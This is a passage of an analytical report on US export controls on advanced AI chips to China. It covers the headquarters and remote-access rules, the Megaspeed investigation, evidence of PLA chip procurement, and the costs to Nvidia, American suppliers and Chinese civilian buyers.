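The October 2022 limit covered chips going to China, but a Chinese company could use American chips in other countries. The invented hospital-scan company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore, have 2,000 A100s delivered to a data centre there and let its engineers in China use them over the internet. It could also rent time on chips owned by a Malaysian company. By 2026 renting was a large business. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes companies that built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology giants.

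BIS could respond by requiring a licence for advanced chips worldwide, which it tried in January 2025, or by identifying which foreign customers were Chinese. A delivery address in Singapore doesn't show who owns the buyer or who will use the chips remotely, so a seller can't tell from it whether the customer is Chinese, as it could from an address in Shanghai. To cover Chinese companies abroad, BIS therefore had to make sellers ask about their customers again, which the country-wide limit had made largely unnecessary.

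The new limits were easier to apply in one respect, because sellers had to find out whether a customer was Chinese rather than whether it did any work for the army.

### The headquarters test

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere in the world that are headquartered in China or whose "ultimate parent company" is. The same rule applies to Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. From 17 November 2023, the hospital-scan company's Singapore subsidiary needed a licence for A100s, as its head office did.

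The revision also required licences for chip exports to a wider group of countries that BIS considered risky. Most buyers there got a presumption of approval, but Chinese-owned buyers did not. Two companies in the same city could therefore face very different reviews for the same chips if one had a Chinese parent.

The headquarters test is much broader than the suspended 50% ownership rule, which applies only after the US government has found a reason to list the owner. The headquarters test covers a Chinese-owned maker of accounting software in Jakarta even if it has no listed owner and no dealings with any military.

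The headquarters test is also easier to apply to Alibaba, which is clearly based in China, than to a start-up with Chinese founders, a holding company in Singapore and money from funds that don't name their investors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has kept the test anyway. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China.

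### Did the requirement lapse in 2025?

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country. In writing it, BIS reorganised the existing requirements, including the one for Chinese-owned companies abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it didn't publish a replacement. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), this left it unclear whether BIS was still enforcing the older requirement for Chinese-owned companies, which had been folded into the Diffusion Rule.

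For about a year, sellers had no clear public answer on whether the limits applied to Chinese companies abroad. On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that no restrictions remained on Chinese companies' access to the best American AI chips. BIS published guidance two days later, on a Sunday.

The guidance confirmed that sellers still needed a licence if the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, wherever the customer was located. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS issued it because companies had been asking whether the 2023 requirement still applied. Lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) also saw it as a clarification more than a new restriction.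 China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls.

Officials in the administration disagreed about whether there had been a gap. BIS maintained that it had enforced the requirement continuously since November 2023. Other officials feared that Chinese companies had used the year of doubt to buy servers with Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced, through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and that the purchases had been legal. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives Alibaba as an example of a company that could have done so. The example doesn't show that Alibaba did, and the officials' fears aren't evidence of how many Blackwells Chinese subsidiaries bought, if any.

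The dispute affects what BIS can do about any such sales. If the requirement never lapsed, the sellers broke the law. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* warned that BIS could then penalise them on a strict liability basis, even if they hadn't known about the Chinese parent. If the requirement did lapse, the sales were legal and BIS can't do much about them. BIS's guidance pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, so BIS seems to have thought there might be some.

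The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance (2026) let genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice". It also didn't restrict rentals, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy Blackwells for its own data centre in Malaysia could still rent them from a Malaysian company.

### Why renting was legal

Export law covers things that move or that change hands within a country. When an engineer in Shenzhen rents a GPU in Malaysia, data crosses the border but the GPU stays where it is. BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In 2009, few people can have expected anyone to rent thousands of processors to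 train a single AI model.

BIS first tried to discourage such rentals in May 2025 by threatening the companies that provided them. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a foreign company could be put on the Entity List, even if it had broken no export rule, for training AI models on behalf of a Chinese company if those models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. To judge their risk, data-centre operators had to know what their customers' models were for. Before 2022, American sellers had failed to answer a similar question about the chips themselves.

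### The rule of November 2026

The rule that finally dealt with rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than to the bureau itself. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in such documents.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pushed for action for months while the Commerce Department obstructed it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that the arrangement was unprecedented and showed that the White House had forced Commerce to publish the rule.

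The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. If a data centre starts to serve such customers after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator must get the licence.

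Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million, the sum of BIS's processing scores for each chip. An A100 scores 4,992, so a data centre reaches the threshold with about 2,400 of them. It would need only about 570 newer chips that score 21,000 each. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives that score as the ceiling for chips that BIS will now consider for export to China case by case.

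The hospital-scan company could therefore rent its 2,000 A100s in Malaysia without bringing the data centre over the limit, provided that the data centre had no other large Chinese customers. An army supplier could likewise rent a hundred chips there to train a drone. The threshold would not stop small jobs like those CSET found in the purchase records of 2020. BIS says the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models that could support weapons programmes, cyberattacks or disinformation. Training and running such models takes far more chips than these small jobs.

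A Chinese company could stay under the threshold by renting 2,000 A100s in each of five places, but only if the data centres were not linked. The rule counts data centres together if a network lets them share resources and work as one. A company could split many small jobs across unconnected sites, but training one large model across them would be very difficult.

| Who orders 5,000 A100s? | From October 2022 | From 17 November 2023 | From 19 November 2026 |
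|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company, for Shanghai | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Its subsidiary, for Singapore | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| A Singaporean company, to rent to Chinese customers | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| A Singaporean company, for its own use in Singapore | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| An American company, for its own use in Singapore | No licence | No licence | No licence, but the seller must report the sale |

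(The table leaves out the Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced.)

The last two rows come from another part of the rule. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the sales. Everyone else in the five countries needs a licence, including a Brazilian hospital with no Chinese owners or customers. None of the five has a policy of military-civil fusion, but sellers there, as in China, couldn't reliably tell safe buyers from risky ones, so BIS again put nearly every buyer under licence. It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips.

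For rentals, though, BIS returned to a rule much like the military end-use rule. The licence requirement depends on what the seller or operator knows about how the chips will be used, and "robust due diligence" includes checking for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of the customer. BIS will review applications case by case, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of renting 5,000 of the best chips in Malaysia than of buying them through a Malaysian subsidiary.

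BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less dangerous. A Chinese video company can therefore rent 5,000 A100s to recommend videos without a licence for the rental. If the company starts using them to train a language model, the data centre operator needs a licence, and its staff have to notice the change even though the customer, the chips and their location are the same.

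A data centre operator can notice a prohibited use more easily than an American company that ships chips to a reseller in Shenzhen and never sees them again. The operator keeps the machines, can often tell a good deal from how a customer uses them, and can cut the customer off. An end-use rule is therefore more workable for rentals than it was for sales. But the operator also has a financial interest in keeping the customer, and it may see only an account in the name of a Singaporean company that is renting for somebody else. The rule covers such indirect access only if the operator knows about it.

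Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", unsurprisingly given what BIS said in 2009 and 2014. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported on 17 November that Nvidia had warned its customers about the rule, which could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

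### Megaspeed

Ownership can be hard to establish even when the customer is enormous, as with Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia chips, puts them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rents them to Chinese technology companies. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, cites reports by Bloomberg and the New York Times that Megaspeed was the region's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS itself traced 50 shipments of restricted GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Those shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1/300 of Megaspeed's reported imports, though C4ADS thinks it missed a lot.

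The American government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that Commerce had opened the investigation after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open.

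On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for license applications covering any item subject to American export law. Most of the companies are part of Megaspeed. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, identifies another, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not state in the rule that any diversion had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

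Investigators suspect that Megaspeed sent restricted chips on to China, which would have been illegal without a licence. Renting chips to Chinese companies from Singapore or Malaysia also undermined the purpose of the limits, but under BIS's earlier opinions it was legal until November 2026.

Ownership may be just as important. From 17 November 2023, Nvidia needed licences to sell to Megaspeed if its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia, but generally didn't need them if Megaspeed was really Singaporean. C4ADS found a "web" of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, but a tie can be much weaker than a Chinese parent company. The joint statement didn't settle the ownership question either. It cited charges against 17 people in six smuggling investigations, mentioned none against Megaspeed, and included a promise to act on "any criminal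 conduct that may have occurred".

After about two years of investigating Megaspeed and its $4.6 billion of reported imports, the government had published no finding that the company smuggled chips and none about who owned it. The government may know more than it has said, since prosecutors rarely publish their evidence before charging anyone. But Nvidia had less information than the government has now when it had to decide whether to sell to Megaspeed.

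The visit was probably easier to arrange than one in China would have been, since the local police took part, but the listing still came 17 months later. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, so the listing mainly affects other suppliers, and it doesn't remove any chips from the data centres. If Megaspeed still rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, it has until February to get a licence. The penalty for not getting one is future export restrictions, but Megaspeed is already under export restrictions.

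## Did the Chinese military get fewer American chips after 2022?

BIS justified the October 2022 limit largely by what the Chinese military could do with the best American AI chips. One test of the limit is whether the military got fewer of those chips afterwards. But the limit could also have worked by making the military wait a year for its chips, pay much more for them, settle for 16 when it wanted 500, or switch to slower Chinese chips.

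A rise in the PLA's purchases of American AI chips wouldn't prove that the limit had failed, because purchases might have risen more without it. Suppose the PLA bought 500 chips a year before the limit and 3,000 a year after it, but would have bought 10,000 a year without it. The PLA would be buying six times as many chips as before, although the limit had cut its purchases by 70%. Something like this is possible, because the PLA's interest in AI has grown a lot since 2022.

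### What WireScreen counted

WireScreen, a New York company that sells data on Chinese businesses, conducted the largest study of the question and announced the results on 1 June 2026 in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*. The company analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. In about 540 of them, PLA units and academies asked for a particular model of chip. WireScreen also traced a network of 374 companies behind the orders.

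WireScreen's customers pay it to trace this kind of supplier, so it has a commercial interest in showing that there are many of them and that they are hard to find. But the records are official Chinese documents, and the counts are probably more reliable than the conclusions drawn from them.

| Nvidia chip | Records | When Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Until late August 2022 |
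| A800 | 70 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Never |
| H800 | 17 | Until October 2023 |

The A100 and A800 together make up nearly half of the 540 requests. WireScreen's public figures don't break the requests down by year, so they don't allow a comparison of purchases before and after the limit. The A100 came out in 2020, so its 177 records include requests from both periods.

The H100 figure is more useful because Nvidia hadn't yet released the chip when Washington restricted it in August 2022, so nearly all 58 requests must have come later. The A800 requests suggest that the limit pushed some army buyers towards a chip with slower connections, but many of those purchases may have been legal, since army buyers could still get A800s from Taiwan under BIS rules.

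In the largest contract WireScreen describes, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) agreed to pay Digital China, a Shenzhen-listed distributor, 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 computers. If each had eight GPUs, the cluster would have 3,792, which is 39 times the 97 chips in CSET's 2020 purchase records. But the price was only about 835,000 yuan per computer. Another Chinese university paid more than that for two Nvidia H200s in 2026, so the true number of GPUs may be much lower.

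### Failed tenders and new middlemen

Most of WireScreen's evidence that the limits hurt the Chinese military concerns delays. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) cites the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute on the Entity List. After the controls of 2022 and 2023, some of its tenders for American AI technology failed, and it had to reissue them in another form. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, said the military lowered some of its technical requirements and took about a year to adapt.

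Tenders also fail for ordinary reasons, such as too few bidders. The Jiangnan case is a plausible example of shortage, but measuring the shortage would require knowing whether GPU tenders failed more often after 2022 than before, and more often than tenders for goods that Washington doesn't restrict. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at NUDT, admitted to Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

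The military adapted partly by using new middlemen. WireScreen found that the suppliers included established technology companies, one-person companies that existed only to bid on contracts from a single listed buyer, and companies that switched from trading food to distributing GPUs on the same day. Some military units asked suppliers to put Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur, so that the order looked like a purchase of Chinese equipment. Much of the effort in these workarounds comes at the start, so a supplier that has found a way to get 20 chips can probably get the next 20 more easily.

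### What the records leave out

A published request for chips does not show that the military received them. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) reports that a logistics department under China's Central Military Commission announced in July 2024 and January 2025 that it intended to buy servers with H100s. Such an announcement comes before the tender, the bids and the award. Even an award shows only that a supplier agreed to deliver, and the supplier may fail to find the chips or send something else. Failed tenders can also inflate the count of requests, because a buyer that tries again publishes a second request for the same chips. Awards are better evidence than requests, since Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before naming it the winner.

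As in 2020, the published records miss secret purchases. Public notices can also be vague. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes an award notice in which a supercomputing centre on the Entity List gave the quantity of Nvidia products only as "one batch". The military can also stop publishing requests, and the 2023–24 requests that CSET collected for a later study are no longer online. If public requests fell, we couldn't tell whether the military wanted fewer chips or had become more careful about what it published.

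Patent applications are better evidence of use. Reuters found that researchers at NUDT and the Seven Sons universities mentioned A100s in 35 applications from the previous two years and Huawei's Ascend chips in 15. But the researchers could have used A100s that arrived legally before the limit.

### Two chips, or eight for seven months

Recent university purchases give some idea of prices. Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 for the Reuters article *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, bought two H200s in October from a little-known Chinese supplier, even though it had been on the Entity List since 2001. Not all the buyers below have military ties.

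| Buyer in 2026 | Chips | Yuan per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200s | 437,350 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s | 256,600 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800s | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | 86,000 |

We can't tell how much the limits added to these prices without knowing what the same chips cost outside China at the time. The H200s cost about $61,500 each, which is a lot for a university department but very little for the Chinese military. Higher prices alone are therefore unlikely to keep the military from buying small numbers of chips.

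C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* identified at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Most of the published evidence is about small orders like these, which a reseller can hide in a larger order of ordinary computer equipment.

Renting has made purchases a worse guide to how much computing the military gets, because a fall in chip purchases could simply mean that it was renting more. In January 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school rented a server with eight H200s for seven months for 441,700 yuan, about what the university later paid for one H200. That works out at about 11 yuan per chip per hour. WireScreen found a much larger deal, in which the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force agreed to spend 20 million yuan on GPU time from Paratera, a Chinese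 company that rents out computing power. At 10 yuan per chip per hour, that would pay for about 230 chips running continuously for a year. When the military rents from a data centre in China, there is no cross-border shipment for American officials to stop.

### Nvidia's partners

Nvidia's website lists almost 1,000 companies as partners, more than 120 of them in China. In July 2026 The Wire China compared that directory with WireScreen's database of Chinese government contracts. It found that at least 23 of the Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that were on the Entity List or had military ties. The buyers included five of the Seven Sons, subsidiaries of three large arms makers and a unit of the PLA. The average contract was worth about $250,000.

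Some of the tenders asked for Nvidia chips or chips with the same specifications, but the records don't show that every deal included Nvidia products. One partner, Shandong Yiran, told The Wire China that none of its military contracts included any. Sales of Nvidia products to listed universities can also be legal if the products are made outside the United States, fall below the performance thresholds and don't contain too many controlled parts.

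Nvidia replied that any company can join its partner network and that joining "does not mean they receive products from us". That's a fair point, and the journalists' matching of public contracts with Nvidia's partner list is better evidence about Nvidia's checks than about the army's supply of chips. Nvidia could have made the same comparison and asked those partners what they had sold.

### Does the PLA need Nvidia?

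Nvidia denies that China's military depends on its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July 2025 that the military "simply can't rely on" American technology (Semafor, *Nvidia CEO downplays China risks ahead of Beijing trip*, 2025). After the WireScreen study, a spokesperson dismissed the idea that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (The Wire China, *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*). The company said China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, "with millions to spare". It also told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than the military had requested.

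"A few dozen" is probably too low. The 24 contracts in CSET's 2020 records averaged four chips each. At that average, the 540 requests in WireScreen's study would add up to about 2,200 chips. This is only a rough illustration, and some of those requests surely failed, but nearly all of them would have to have failed for the total to be a few dozen.

Nvidia is right that 2,200 chips are few by the standards of a leading AI company. They could still be very useful to an army, because some military tasks need only a few chips. In January 2024, a Beijing cyber unit wanted four servers with A100s and required them to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords.

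The claim about Chinese chips is harder to judge. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) cites reports that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which together would have less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors would produce. China's AI companies could use far more chips than that, but 750,000 would easily fill all the PLA's published requests if the PLA had priority.

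The Chinese military is already buying Chinese hardware. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan for 100 Trust, a private company whose AI computers run mainly on Huawei chips. If the limits forced the PLA to accept worse chips, that would be a partial success. But Beijing encourages its military to buy Chinese technology regardless of the limits, so they aren't the only reason for the switch.

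### Models trained on American chips

The Chinese military can benefit from American chips without owning or renting any. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the military published in 2023 and 2024. These included requests for software to predict political events, find American ships and submarines, control more than 80 aircraft at once, and make deepfakes. Most requests had fairly small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests trials more than finished weapons. The study concluded that looser chip controls would help the military, but its support for that is limited because the researchers left most requests for chips to a later study and couldn't tell which systems the military had adopted.

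Two of the researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, made the case more directly in April 2026. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes two ways in which American computing power reaches the PLA. The PLA can buy chips or time on them, or it can use Chinese AI models that companies trained on American chips or distilled from American models (that is, trained on those models' answers). In May 2025 a PLA laboratory combined the two when it asked for 16 H100s to support research that used models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Other units wanted DeepSeek models for translation, flight-path analysis and control of groups of unmanned vehicles.

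The military's use of civilian models matters more to the case for country-wide limits. Suppose a Chinese company with no military customers trains a language model on 10,000 American GPUs and publishes it for anyone to download. A military laboratory then copies the model and runs it on one server, perhaps with Huawei chips. The GPU sale would have passed even perfect screening, because the buyer had no military links. Washington could have slowed the military's progress only by limiting the civilian company's computing power.

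A limit is also more likely to affect the training of a large model than the purchase of one server, because very large orders are harder to hide. But it hasn't cut off China's AI companies either. The Wire China cites a CNAS estimate that smugglers brought around 140,000 American chips into China in 2024, perhaps supplying as much as 40% of the computing power used to train AI models. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that developers trained more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware.

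The argument has weaknesses. It hardly depends on military-civil fusion, since any army can download a published model. It is closer to Sullivan's case for keeping the largest possible lead over China. Chip limits also do little about distillation, which requires access to an American model as well as chips, or about models that American companies publish themselves.

It is also unclear how much a better language model would help the PLA. Bresnick accepts that several military uses of AI, particularly recognising objects in images, don't necessarily need advanced chips. He calls export controls a "delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time. McFaul and Bresnick also say they can't judge from their documents how much the PLA uses American chips.

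### Did the limits reduce, delay or stop the flow?

The limits almost certainly did not stop the Chinese military from getting American chips. No single tender proves a delivery, but army units kept asking for H100s for years and suppliers kept winning the contracts, which is unlikely if no chips were arriving. Northwestern Polytechnical's record of its H200 purchase also suggests that chips got through, at least to a university that works closely with the military.

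The evidence for delay is reasonable but narrow, consisting mainly of the Jiangnan Institute's failed tenders, Costello's estimate of about a year and Zhu's admission. A year could matter a good deal in a field that moves as fast as AI, but the estimate is of how long buyers took to find new suppliers, so later orders didn't necessarily all arrive a year late too.

The limits probably left the PLA with fewer chips than it would have bought if Nvidia had been free to sell to everyone in China, though this is much less certain. Lower technical requirements and failed tenders both suggest that some buyers went without. The reduction was probably greatest for very large clusters, which are harder to assemble from small lots. But the public records can't show how big the reduction was, or whether the PLA now has fewer American chips than it had in 2022, and it could well have more.

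## What did the limits cost civilian buyers and American sellers?

The country-wide limit also applied to Chinese buyers with no military business, and American companies could lose customers when sales were refused. Some of these costs appear in company accounts. Others appear only in forecasts or in complaints from businesses that want looser rules, which are less reliable. Nvidia's first forecast, for example, was too pessimistic.

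### Nvidia's sales in China

In August 2022, Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales in a single quarter. When it reported that quarter's results in November, it said sales of alternative products in China had largely made up for the loss.

| Year ending in late January | China revenue, by billing address (share of total) | China revenue, by customer's headquarters (share of total) |
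|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion (26%) | – |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion (21%) | – |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion (17%) | $12.3 billion (20%) |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion (13%) | $25.0 billion (19%) |
| 2026 | – | $19.7 billion (9%) |

The table has two columns because Nvidia changed how it assigns sales to regions. Its older annual reports went by where it sent the bill, and Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* repeats two of those figures. The latest annual report, excerpted in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, goes by the customer's headquarters, so a Chinese company's purchase through Singapore now counts as Chinese. Comparing figures across the columns would be misleading, since the two figures for 2025 alone differ by $8 billion.

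Measured by the older method, Nvidia's China revenue roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, even though the limits were in force for almost all of that time. Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, and then the H20, a weaker chip designed after BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell over those years because sales elsewhere grew even faster. The limits may still have cost Nvidia a lot, since it might have sold far more without them, but its accounts don't record lost sales.

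The clearest loss came in April 2025, when Washington began to require a licence for the H20. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock on hand and purchase commitments to suppliers, after first telling investors to expect up to $5.5 billion. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that in the quarter to April 2025 the company sold China $4.6 billion of data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H20. In the same quarter of 2026 it shipped none. Its total revenue from Chinese customers fell from $9.7 billion to $4.6 billion, so the lost Hopper sales account for most of the $5.1 billion drop.

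Over the same period, Nvidia's worldwide revenue rose by 85%. In November, Nvidia announced that revenue had reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about twice the figure of a year earlier. The company expects about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

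Lost revenue also overstates the loss if Nvidia can sell the same factory output to other customers. If its suppliers can make a million chips and American data centres would buy them all, losing a sale in China costs Nvidia little. The H20s were harder to sell elsewhere because Nvidia had designed them to stay under a limit that applied in China, and customers in most other countries could buy something better.

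### Suppliers that found no new customers

Smaller companies may fare worse. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or the Unverified List. They compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers. Tariffs and slow growth in China should have affected both groups, so a difference between them probably comes from the listings.

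In the 20 trading days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than general market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and multiplying that by the 156 suppliers in the sample gives the study's headline figure of $130 billion. That figure is a kind of forecast, since share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn. It covers events between 2010 and 2022, so it isn't an annual cost.

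The companies' accounts measure the loss more directly. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to the comparison group, and banks lent them less and charged them more. Their investment in buildings and equipment didn't fall significantly. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers didn't replace their lost Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or in friendly countries.

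These are costs of end-user rules, and they show that screening buyers one by one was expensive for American sellers. The study provides little evidence about the country-wide limit of October 2022, which came at the end of its sample, so adding the $130 billion to Nvidia's H20 charge would not give the cost of that limit.

Screening also hurt Chinese civilians. After a listing, suppliers ended 50–75% more relationships with *unlisted* Chinese customers and took on 60–68% fewer new Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared that other Chinese companies would resell to the listed one, or that BIS would list those companies next. A hospital supplier could thus lose its American source of parts without appearing on any list. A country-wide limit on a few powerful chips might cause fewer such losses, because sellers of weaker chips can see that their products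 are below the threshold. But the old lists remain in force, so suppliers still have the same fears.

### Complaints about delays

*Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China (Zheng, 2026)* reports a July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council. Of the companies that answered, 95% complained of long licence reviews and 71% had experienced delays for exports to China. More than a third had lost tens of millions of dollars or more because of delays, and 73% said delays had cost them sales to Chinese competitors.

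Only 31 companies took part, and some questions drew about 20 answers. The figures for losses and lost sales (36%, 55%, 64% and 73%) probably rest on even fewer, because all four match what a group of 11 companies would produce. If so, "73%" means eight companies. Kyle Sullivan's *Member Survey 2026* (2026) describes the US-China Business Council as an association of around 270 American companies that do business in China. Its members would gain from faster approvals, and those still waiting for a licence had the most reason to reply. In the Council's broader survey of members, around 40% reported harm from American export controls, according to its *China's 2026 Legislative Agenda*.

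The complaint about slowness is still well founded. Zheng cites BIS's own reports to Congress, which show that the average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, while the number of applications processed fell by nearly 20%. A CSIS survey from early 2026, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, found that more than half of the technology exporters who responded had lost business because of delays. Among those willing to give a figure, 76% had more than $10 million of exports waiting, though delayed exports may still go ahead, so these amounts aren't necessarily lost sales.

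Both surveys cover licences for all sorts of products rather than AI chips in particular, and the slowdown came more than two years after the country-wide limit. BIS could fix much of the slowdown by hiring more licensing officers and answering calls, without changing who may buy an A100. The surveys are more useful as a warning that case-by-case approval works badly if the agency takes a year to decide a case.

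### Chinese companies, universities and hospitals

We know less about how much the limits harmed Chinese civilian buyers, because US law keeps licence applications confidential and a buyer that expects a refusal has little reason to try to order.

Among civilian buyers, the big technology companies have said the most about the limits' effects. In November 2023, a month after BIS tightened the thresholds, Alibaba cancelled its plan to spin off its cloud-computing business and blamed uncertainty caused by the chip limits. Its shares fell by about 9% in New York that day. Alibaba may have had other reasons to drop the plan, and blaming the limits spared its management embarrassment. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told a Chinese news site in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. DeepSeek still trained a very good language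 model on H800s. The limits clearly made these companies' work harder, but how much better their models would otherwise have been is unknown.

At least some of the prices universities paid are known. Shenzhen University, for example, paid 256,600 yuan for each H100 in 2026. If the limits work partly by raising prices, they will tend to price out poor civilian buyers before the PLA, which is the opposite of their purpose.

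Evidence on medicine and science is even scarcer. After the 2023 revision put the A800 out of reach, the invented hospital-scan company could turn to Nvidia's H20 or its smaller L20 and L2. Since April 2025 the H20 has also required a licence. The company could rent chips abroad or buy from Huawei, but its engineers would then have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips and test it again before any hospital relied on it. This would probably take months and slow the company's progress rather than shut it down. A hospital that only runs the finished software needs far fewer chips and may have barely been affected. These are guesses based on how such companies work, and a survey of Chinese hospitals and laboratories would be better evidence.

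### Sales passed to Huawei

American sellers' most serious complaint is that if Nvidia can't sell in China, its customers will turn to Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, giving them the money and experience to improve.

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. In October 2025 he put it at zero. Huang wanted the limits loosened, and he didn't publish the calculations behind these figures. Nvidia's China revenue was growing fast during the first drop, so Chinese chipmakers must have gained much of their share by meeting new demand. The zero fits better with Nvidia's accounts, since the company still assumes no Chinese data-centre computing revenue in its latest outlook. But a share of official sales excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies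 rent abroad.

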